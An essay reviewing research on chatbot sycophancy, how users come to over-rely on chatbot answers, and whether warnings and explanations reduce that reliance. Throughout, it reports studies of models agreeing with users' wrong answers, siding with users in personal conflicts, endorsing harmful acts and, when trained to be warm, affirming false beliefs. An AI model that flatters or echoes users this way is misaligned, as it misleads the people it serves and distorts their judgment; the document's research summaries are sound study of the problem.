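Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement less informative but not its disagreement, because the partly sycophantic chatbot disagrees only when it has judged the question independently. Asking again can make a user more overconfident. If a tenant is 60% sure and the chatbot that always agrees tells her three times that she is right, she should still be 60% sure, but she will be 99% sure if she counts its answers as three independent opinions.

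She can make this mistake without being vain or careless. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only error is believing that the chatbot judged the question independently. She can test that belief by opening a new chat and asking as if she thought the lease banned dogs. If the chatbot agrees with that too, its agreement with her original view is no evidence that she was right.

### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

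A chatbot can also mislead people by giving them only evidence that fits what they already think. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a person who has seen some evidence and proposes one explanation for it. The probability that they propose a given explanation equals the probability they assign to its being true. An unbiased chatbot ignores the proposal and supplies more evidence from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one generates evidence as if the proposal were true. The person assumes that the evidence is unbiased and updates their beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability.

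Suppose 100 people each give explanation A a 60% chance and explanation B a 40% chance, and A is true. Evidence favouring A turns up 80% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when B is. A sycophantic chatbot selects evidence as if the user's proposed explanation were true. If 60 people propose A and 40 propose B, 48 of the first group and eight of the second see evidence for A. Those 56 people become 86% sure of A, while the other 44 drop to 27%, so average confidence in A is still 60%. With an unbiased chatbot, 80 people would see evidence for A, and the average would rise to 74%.

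Batista and Griffiths prove that, for any set of explanations, a sycophantic chatbot cannot change the average belief of the people who ask it, because across all of them it supplies each kind of evidence exactly as often as they already expected to see it. But someone who sticks to one explanation and keeps receiving evidence that matches it becomes more and more certain of it, whether or not it is true.

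They tested this with 557 people recruited through Prolific, using a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They made three guesses, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence before the second and third. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, but a person could easily guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

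| How the chatbot chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so lavish praise did no more harm than the model's normal behaviour. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a guess as a request for supporting examples, so GPT-5.1's responses may not have come from a tendency to please users.

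The difference in results between random sequences and the model's normal behaviour is far too large to be chance. People whose sequences fitted their guess also ended up clearly more confident than people whose sequences contradicted it, but the difference in how many of them found the rule could be chance. People shown random sequences were more likely to leave before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess), which may have distorted the confidence figures. The task was also a number puzzle, which matters much less to people than their politics or their marriage.

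In the three groups with special instructions about sequences, every sequence obeyed the true rule, so checking them one by one, as a reader might check a citation, would have found nothing wrong. A participant who suspected that the numbers had to go up by two needed to see a sequence such as 2, 8, 14, which breaks that rule but obeys the true one. Someone researching a hunch with a chatbot likewise needs to ask what would count against it.

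### How often chatbots take the user's side

Batista and Griffiths cite two tests of sycophancy on factual questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models from seven families agreed with a wrong answer an average of 64% of the time after a remark such as "I believe the answer is X", with family averages ranging from 47% to 95%. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases involving medicine and mathematics, but models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 15%. The 15% figure is the better guide to how often a user's objection does harm.

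Personal advice is a common use of chatbots, but it is harder to score because there is seldom an answer to look up. Among people in the UK who use chatbots at least weekly, 31% told Enock and Margetts that they use them for personal or emotional support at least occasionally. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

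The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear side, they endorsed the statement 47% of the time. A typical model did so for only about 1,400 statements, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. Averaged over all the tests, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

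Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, objected in a letter to *Science* that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they flatter too. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes the researchers' reply that they chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people commonly expect this of an adviser, and that results were similar with paid online judges. Meng is probably right that a close friend would also take the user's side, but people know this about their friends and can allow for it.

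These rates describe models that companies have since replaced, and sycophancy can change from one update to the next. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. The most recent model in these studies is GPT-5.1, but its puzzle results can't be compared with the other models' rates of agreement. The 51% and 64% figures may therefore not apply to newer chatbots.

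### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a chatbot made either to approve or to disapprove.

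After the live chat, people whose chatbot had approved rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. People also rated the approving chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers little commercial reason to change it.

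None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The figures therefore combine the effects of approval and disapproval, and do not show how much worse off people were than if they had asked nobody. Some participants in the live chats may also have been in the right.

The results on what participants believed about their adviser are the most useful for deciding what to explain to people. Some participants were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Those who were told it was a person trusted the reply more, but it changed their view of the conflict no more than it changed the others'. A warm, human-like style made no difference to that view either. However, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and many described the approving chatbot as "fair" or "honest"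 when it had only echoed them.

This fits the tenant's mistake, since an objective adviser's agreement should count. It doesn't prove that the belief made people easier to influence, since people may call a source objective because they like its verdict. Correcting the belief may not be enough, either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that explicit labels about sycophancy lowered trust but did not reliably reduce sycophancy's influence.

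Agreement seems to affect political opinions in a similar way. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also came to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. The researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, warn of AI "echo chambers" and blame people's "blindness" to sycophancy as well as their liking for it.

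In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one manipulative in some way. Participants readily spotted unsupported agreement, but they often missed flattery or considered it normal politeness. They had a neutral reply for comparison, which people using a chatbot at home do not.

### Warm models and wrong answers

A warm style did not make agreement more persuasive in the experiments on personal conflicts, but training a model to be warm can change what it says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a friendlier style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version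 on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

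The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models' error rates ranged from three points above the originals to 13 points below, so warmth, rather than retraining in general, probably caused the warm models' extra errors. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. One possible cause is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models learn the two habits together from human conversations.

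Commercial developers may use training methods that avoid this trade-off, so a friendly chatbot is not necessarily less accurate than a formal one. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. About three quarters of the regular users in Enock and Margetts' survey said they do not usually change a chatbot's tone settings, so for most people the developer decides how warm it sounds.

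### Whether people who see a mind take more advice

A person can take a chatbot's agreement for independent judgement without believing that it has a mind, much as people trust a thermometer. Finding a chatbot human-like is different from both. Of the regular users in the same survey, 45% said that chatbots feel slightly human-like, 36% moderately and 5% completely. These users may not believe that chatbots have minds, since a character in a novel can also feel human to a reader who knows she is invented.

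*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people who see a mind in a chatbot are more likely to follow its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 US adults said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. The advice came from earlier participants. The 410 adults also rated how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of 20 other mental states, on scales from 1 to 100.

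The 20 states formed two groups. Intelligence covered abilities such as memory, planning and reasoning, and experience covered feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence but only 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible rating, and half chose 6 or less.

| Belief about ChatGPT | Link with taking its advice |
|---|---|
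| It has intelligence | Clearly more likely |
| It has feelings | Slightly less likely |
| It is conscious | No more likely |

People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to follow its advice. A survey of trust alone would therefore have been a poor guide to their behaviour. Following the advice helped little, because it was right about 62% of the time, the same as participants' own first answers. Participants who saw more accurate advice were no more likely to accept it.

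The study measured beliefs people already held, so it does not show that changing those beliefs would change how much advice they take. It also dealt with factual questions, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion might matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health, where a person may want an adviser who understands how they feel. For factual questions, though, telling people a chatbot has no feelings would probably do little to stop them following wrong answers, and most of these participants hardly believed it had any.

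Scientists still disagree about whether any current AI system is conscious, and it is also an open question whether models have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. Neither question has much to do with whether a model's advice is reliable. A calculator, for example, has no feelings but does arithmetic reliably. Someone who thinks a model might be conscious can treat it politely and still check any medicine dose it suggests.

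### Reported cases of delusion and self-harm

Researchers writing about sycophancy often mention people who came to serious harm after using chatbots. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) refers to an app developer who came to believe they were living in an AI simulation after long conversations with chatbots. The paper uses the phrase "AI psychosis", a popular label rather than a medical diagnosis. Shi and colleagues write that a chatbot was "reportedly implicated" in the suicide of a Belgian user after emotionally coercive exchanges. Cheng and colleagues cite news coverage of a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide.

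A lawsuit contains one side's allegations. Saved conversations can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are becoming ill, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse. To separate these effects, investigators would need the person's medical history, the full conversations, and comparisons with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

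The number of cases cannot settle the matter either. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops delusions each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 120,000 people, many of whom would have recent chats that mention their delusions. But if chatbots worsened the delusions of only 1% of them, that would still be 1,200 people a year, so a rare harm could still be serious.

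Sycophancy could plausibly contribute. In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, a reasonable person becomes surer of a false idea as the chatbot keeps supplying support for it. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a paper by Kartik Chandra of MIT and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about delusions. Such models show that this spiral is possible, but not how often it happens. The number puzzle took most people about five minutes, and the researchers measured how sure they were, not whether they became ill.

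It is even less clear what part misconceptions played. Someone with a strange theory who takes the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation has a false belief about the chatbot, and correcting it early might help. But a person in despair may know that the chatbot is a program that tends to agree and keep writing to it because it replies at any hour. More information about language models would do little for that person. The experiments on warmth suggest that what the model writes may matter more than what the user knows about it, since the warm models made the most extra errors when users said they were sad.

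## Which misconceptions lead to the most harmful reliance

Six beliefs can lead people to use chatbots badly. People may think that a chatbot looks up its answers, that an answer is right if it is worded confidently, or that it is right if it comes with an explanation. They may also think that a chatbot that succeeds at hard tasks will succeed at easy ones, that its agreement is an independent opinion, or that it has a mind like a person's. A short message has room for perhaps two of these beliefs, so its writers need a way to choose which to address.

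### A rule for ranking beliefs

The harm a misconception causes depends partly on how many people hold it and how much it raises their chance of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose 45% of people hold belief A, and it raises their acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percentage points. Belief A then adds 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 acceptances per 100 wrong answers. If 20% hold belief B, and it raises their acceptance by 25 points, it adds 0.20 × 25 = 5. Belief B leads to more than twice as many mistakes even though fewer than half as many people hold it.

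The rule's other three factors are how often the relevant kind of error occurs, how severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people who hold the misconception a message could persuade to drop it. All the figures here are invented.

| | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra acceptances per 100 wrong answers | 2.25 | 5 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 answers | 200 | 50 |
| Extra acceptances per 1,000 answers | 4.5 | 2.5 |
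| Harm from each one | 1 | 10 |
| Total harm | 4.5 | 25 |
| Believers a message would correct | 50% | 10% |
| Harm the message would prevent | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Belief B does far more harm, but few people give it up, so a message about either would prevent about the same amount.

A belief that makes people accept more wrong answers may also make them accept more right ones. If belief A raises acceptance of the 800 right answers by the same 5 points, people accept 18 more right answers along with the 4.5 additional wrong ones. Correcting the belief would do more good than harm only if acting on a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. The same method can rank beliefs that cause undertrust, by counting the right answers that people reject because of them.

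### What researchers know about each belief

In the table below, "experimental" covers randomised experiments on people and controlled tests of models. "Correlational" covers surveys and other studies without random assignment, and "case evidence" means individual incidents.

| Belief | How many hold it | Effect on accepting wrong answers | How often the errors occur | Severity and reversibility | Whether it can be changed |
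|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It looks up its answers | Correlational | Case evidence | Experimental | Case evidence | Unknown |
| Confident wording shows accuracy | Unknown | Experimental | Experimental | Unknown | Unknown |
| Its explanations show accuracy | Unknown | Experimental | Experimental | Case evidence | Unknown |
| Success at hard tasks carries over to easy ones | Experimental, but no percentage | Unknown | Experimental | Unknown | Experimental |
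| Its agreement is independent | Unknown | Experimental | Experimental | Case evidence | Experimental |
| It has a mind like a person's | Correlational | Correlational | Unknown | Case evidence | Experimental |

Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Labels about sycophancy, however, lowered trust but did not reliably reduce the influence of sycophancy. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that describing chatbots as companions affects which mental capacities people think they have, though the effects on reliance were less straightforward.

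The biggest weakness is in the column on accepting wrong answers. In the three rows marked "experimental", researchers changed what the chatbot wrote, such as whether it gave an explanation or approved of the user, but they didn't change what people believed about it. A fluent answer can sway even someone who knows that fluency doesn't prove an answer is right, so these experiments don't measure the effect of the beliefs. None of the six beliefs has a measured figure to replace the invented 5 or 25 points, and any ranking is partly a matter of judgement.

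### How the order changes with the use

| Use | Probably most harmful | Next | Probably least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Confident wording shows accuracy | Success at hard tasks carries over | It has a mind |
| Legal work | It looks up its answers | Its explanations show accuracy | It has a mind |
| Personal advice | Its agreement is independent | It has a mind | It looks up its answers |
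| Everyday facts | Success at hard tasks carries over | It looks up its answers | It has a mind |

Relying on chatbots for health advice can do the most severe harm, because some of that harm is permanent. It is also common. Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,163 US chatbot users for *Human Purpose in Peril*, and 49% said a chatbot had played a part in managing a medical condition. Most patients cannot judge whether medical advice is correct, so they have little to go on but its wording. The next most harmful misconception is that a model that can do hard tasks can also do easier ones. Someone who has heard that models pass medical exams may expect one to ask what other medicines they take, as a doctor would.

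In legal work, the most harmful misconception is that a chatbot looks up its answers, followed by the belief that its account of its own answers can be trusted, because both helped put invented cases into the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*.

In personal advice, the most harmful misconception is taking a chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion, because chatbots that expressed approval left people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. People can often repair that harm by apologising later, but some friendships won't recover. The belief that a chatbot has a mind ranks second only because believing it can feel emotion might matter more in this kind of advice, which nobody has shown. The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers hardly matters here, since personal advice seldom has a record to look up. Agreement can also do damage outside personal advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025)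 reports that sycophantic chatbots misled novices who were trying to fix machine-learning programs.

Most errors about everyday facts do little harm, so rejecting good answers can be as harmful as accepting bad ones. Many people already have only limited trust in such answers. The Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Errors are more harmful on simple questions with serious consequences, such as when voter registration closes. People who assume that easy questions get correct answers are most likely to be misled on these.

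### Whether people who know less rely on AI more

These rankings assume that people would act differently if they knew better. One reason to think so is that people who know less about AI are often keener to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of this link. In one, 1,006 Americans answered 25 questions about AI, then said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. For every five more questions people got right, their preference was about half a point closer to the person on a seven-point scale. Yet all 36 executives whom the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at people who knew more about AI.

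Tully and colleagues measured people's willingness to use AI, not whether they accepted wrong answers. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain their interest. Tully and colleagues attribute it to a feeling that AI is magical. For tasks that people do not associate with distinctly human qualities, those who knew more were more willing to use AI. Making AI seem less magical might therefore discourage people from using it but not help them spot its errors.

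*The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested the premise more directly and found that people's knowledge of chatbots did not predict whether they fact-checked a chatbot's answers. Personal tendency mattered most, with some people prone to check and others not, whatever the context. However, people who knew more about chatbots gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that knowledge helps people judge what they read even if it doesn't prompt them to look anything up.

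O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which players who estimated an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often. Better players may have been better at both judging the agent and winning, but together with the results on fact-checking, the study suggests that people's beliefs about AI matter even if correcting them doesn't make people check more.

### Cognitive surrender

The main rival explanation is that people accept wrong answers because thinking takes effort. Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the problem.

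In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without access to the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

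The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide, although it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone has stopped thinking. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, which suggests that their beliefs played a part. People who scored lower on a short intelligence test were also more likely to follow them, and some may have thought hard and still missed the mistake. If haste were the main cause, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle should have changed how often people followed wrong answers, but it made no clear difference in a second experiment.

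In a third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones (92% compared with 88%), so their trust was better calibrated, not just lower. Payment gives people a reason to make an effort, while feedback can correct what they believe about the chatbot. Because these participants received both, the experiment cannot show which helped.

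In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, about visual details in films such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult one declined 6%.

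In a later experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Among people with a chatbot, these incentives raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%, and people consulted it slightly less often. They still declined only 2% of the questions, and their average confidence was about 74%. If they had been right 74% of the time, they would have earned nearly five cents a question, but they lost more than six. Answering was sensible given their confidence, so their mistake looks more like a false belief about what the chatbot could answer correctly than a lack of effort.

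The stakes were small, however, and larger sums might have had more effect. In another experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, and people with a chatbot declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without one. The questions were also unusual, and three newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest. The same confidence could therefore be much more reasonable with a better chatbot.

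Feedback alone makes a large difference to whether people can tell a good assistant from a bad one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant for up to five minutes each. When they saw the correct answer after each discussion, assistants with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants with a record of being wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for the assistants that had been right. Participants could not tell good assistants from bad ones through discussion alone. They needed the correct answers, which people outside experiments often never see.

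### How often people check

In surveys, many people say they check chatbots' answers. Two thirds of the chatbot users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they cross-checked answers against other kinds of source, and 73% said they followed a chatbot's recommendations at least sometimes. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported moderate double-checking, averaging 3.4 on a scale where 3 was neutral. Their answers about the time checking takes and about not knowing how to check were also close to neutral, so neither stood out as the main obstacle.

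Observed rates of cross-checking are much lower than the rates people report in surveys. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people used the references in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT users did so most, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. The surveys and these measurements can both be right, because someone who opens a source for one answer in eight can truthfully say that she cross-checks.

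In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people which online sources they had used for health information in the past year, and whether they had checked or followed that information (*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2025).

| Source | People who used it | Cross-checked it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
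| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Health apps | 54 | 11.3% | 58.5% |
| Voice assistants | 24 | 12.5% | 41.7% |

Few chatbot users checked the advice they read, but they were also less likely to follow it than people who used most other sources. Some may not have checked because they never meant to follow the advice. People rated chatbots about as trustworthy as the other sources, so lower trust does not explain why chatbot users were less likely to follow what they read.

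With only 63 chatbot users, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for checking advice and 12 for following it. Chatbots may therefore not differ from forums in either behavior, or from social media in how often people follow advice. But the 17-point gap in checking between chatbots and social media is probably too large to be chance. The survey also doesn't show whether the people who followed advice were the ones who had checked it. Twelve chatbot users checked advice and 30 followed it, so between 18 and 30 of them (29% to 48%) followed advice without checking any. The same calculation gives 14% to 51% for search engines, so following unchecked advice could have been more common with either source.

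Habit and convenience probably explain some of the low rates. About half of the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they felt lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time when using chatbots, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people with little trust in a model may still follow it when a task demands more attention than they can give. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted false information in chatbots' answers and recorded people's mouse and keyboard activity. Those who accepted more of the false information kept going back to the chatbot's answers throughout the task, while those who accepted less tended to read the instructions carefully first and work more independently after checking. These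 patterns are consistent with habit, but also with a belief that the chatbot is usually right.

### A study that could separate belief from effort

An experiment could settle much of this by independently varying what people believe and how much effort it takes them to check an answer. Researchers would give a random half of the participants a short explanation correcting one belief, such as the idea that every citation comes from a record, and the other half an equally long text on an unrelated subject. Every answer would link to a source. For a random half of each group, the link would open at the relevant sentence, and for the rest, at the top of a long document. Everyone would see the same kind of link, so the presence of a link could not serve as a warning to only some of them.

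The invented figures below show how many wrong answers people might accept under three possible explanations.

| Main cause of acceptance | Neither change | Belief corrected | Checking made easy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Effort of checking | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Either one is enough | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

In the last case, an explanation and easier links would each appear to fail if tested separately, although using both together would halve the number of mistakes.

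The researchers would need to measure the belief before and after the explanation. Otherwise, an explanation that failed to change the belief would look like evidence that beliefs don't affect reliance. They would also need to record separately whether people doubted an answer, checked it and relied on it, and include plenty of correct answers to see whether people started rejecting those. Repeating the test a month later would show whether people who still held the correct belief had gone back to accepting answers without checking them.

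## Do warnings and explanations of risk work?

Most people who use chatbots have probably seen a warning. ChatGPT and Gemini show a disclaimer next to the conversation, a short general notice such as "AI can make mistakes". The disclaimer is easy to add and quick to read, but it doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested whether it has any effect, and whether more detailed or more pointed warnings work better.

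### A disclaimer compared with fuller explanations

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for health information in November 2026, with 500 US adults recruited through Prolific. One group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" under a chatbot's replies. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a health conversation that went wrong, and explained the problem. Readers also said how important the risk was and whether they had known about it.

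The cards came in four versions. Some people read about general risks of language models, and others read about health risks from the taxonomy that Zhou and others had developed for public health. Within each group, some people also read cards explaining why the errors arise, for instance that a model picks its words by probability. Both variations follow the mental-models method, which favours messages that fit the reader's decision and explain how the hazard works.

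Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered 11 questions about trusting chatbots with health information. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 among people who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = −0.45). This means a randomly chosen person who read the cards would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw only the disclaimer about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

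Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26). The general cards also used health examples, so the examples alone do not explain the difference. But the two sets described different risks, which may explain the larger drop.

Explaining why errors arise had a smaller effect on trust (d = −0.21). If explanations had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time (p = .071), just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. A second test put the figure at 4.6%, just under the limit. The explanations may well lower trust slightly, but this experiment was too small to settle it.

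Contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with only the disclaimer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither health-specific content nor explanations of mechanism raised confidence.

### Who changed their minds, and about which tasks

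Participants first answered two questions that tested their knowledge of AI. Among those who then saw only the disclaimer, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest that they could decide when to use them. The cards lowered these people's trust the most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed participants. Only the better-informed became more confident in their decisions after reading the cards. People who dislike analytical thinking became less confident.

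These findings are exploratory. The researchers reported ten such comparisons, enough to give about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if no real relationships exist. The link between knowledge and confidence (p = .001) remains significant after a standard correction for this, but the links between knowledge and trust (p = .033) and between analytical thinking and confidence (p = .019) do not. Two quiz questions are also a rough measure of what someone knows about AI.

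Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and using a search engine for five kinds of task. The table shows how far the cards shifted their preference away from the chatbot.

| Task | Shift in preference (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | .441 |
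| Companionship | −0.07 | .596 |

Only the first two shifts are statistically significant, but the third is nearly as large, so the results don't show that the cards worked for medical questions and failed for therapy. Companionship is a clearer exception. It was the only task for which people preferred chatbots to search engines, whether or not they had read the cards. That may be weak evidence about whether warnings work, because a list of web pages offers little companionship. Comparing chatbots with phoning a friend might have produced a different result.

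### What the fall in trust means

Nobody in this experiment had to decide whether a particular answer was right. The cards could have made people more discerning, like user B in the invented example of 100 answers, or just more suspicious, like user C, and average trust would have fallen either way.

Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a corrective for overtrust, which assumes that 3.13 was too high. The experiment did not measure how accurate chatbots are on these subjects, so 2.73 could equally be too low. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the people who knew least benefited. Their trust moved towards that of better-informed participants, which is an improvement only if the better-informed were about right.

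Participants' written comments suggest that some learned to spot errors, while others came to distrust AI in general. One wrote that some replies had seemed fine "before it was pointed out what was wrong with them". Another concluded that "AI can not be trusted". Many said they would verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

A few people misread the cards. One took a privacy example to mean that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Others rejected explanations that didn't match their own experience. One objected that chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes", which is true of those that search the web. Readers can therefore reject an explanation of how a model works if it leaves out features the product adds, such as web search.

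The experiment also measured effects on trust only within minutes of participants reading the disclaimer or the cards. Every group saw one or the other, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer alone makes any difference.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial of the disclaimer with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After they chose a diagnosis, they read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. Half saw the feedback with a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

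The title is more definite than the result. The trial gives no sign that the disclaimer works, but it was poorly suited to detecting an effect. Few students changed their minds in either group, so the warning had little room to reduce the number. The margin of error is also wide. If 15.3% of unwarned students switch, the results are compatible with anywhere from about 8% to about 32% of warned students switching. The researchers also deliberately made each case fit both diagnoses, so students who kept their first diagnosis were no more correct than those who switched.

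Blanchard and colleagues describe a more demanding test by Bo, Wan and Anderson, in which 400 people received advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. Three measures, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But none generally made people better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice, and in some conditions people became more confident after making bad decisions.

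A disclaimer might even raise trust. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026) reported that some readers took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One respondent said the notice made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. This is plausible, since people tend to think better of an adviser who admits gaps in their knowledge.

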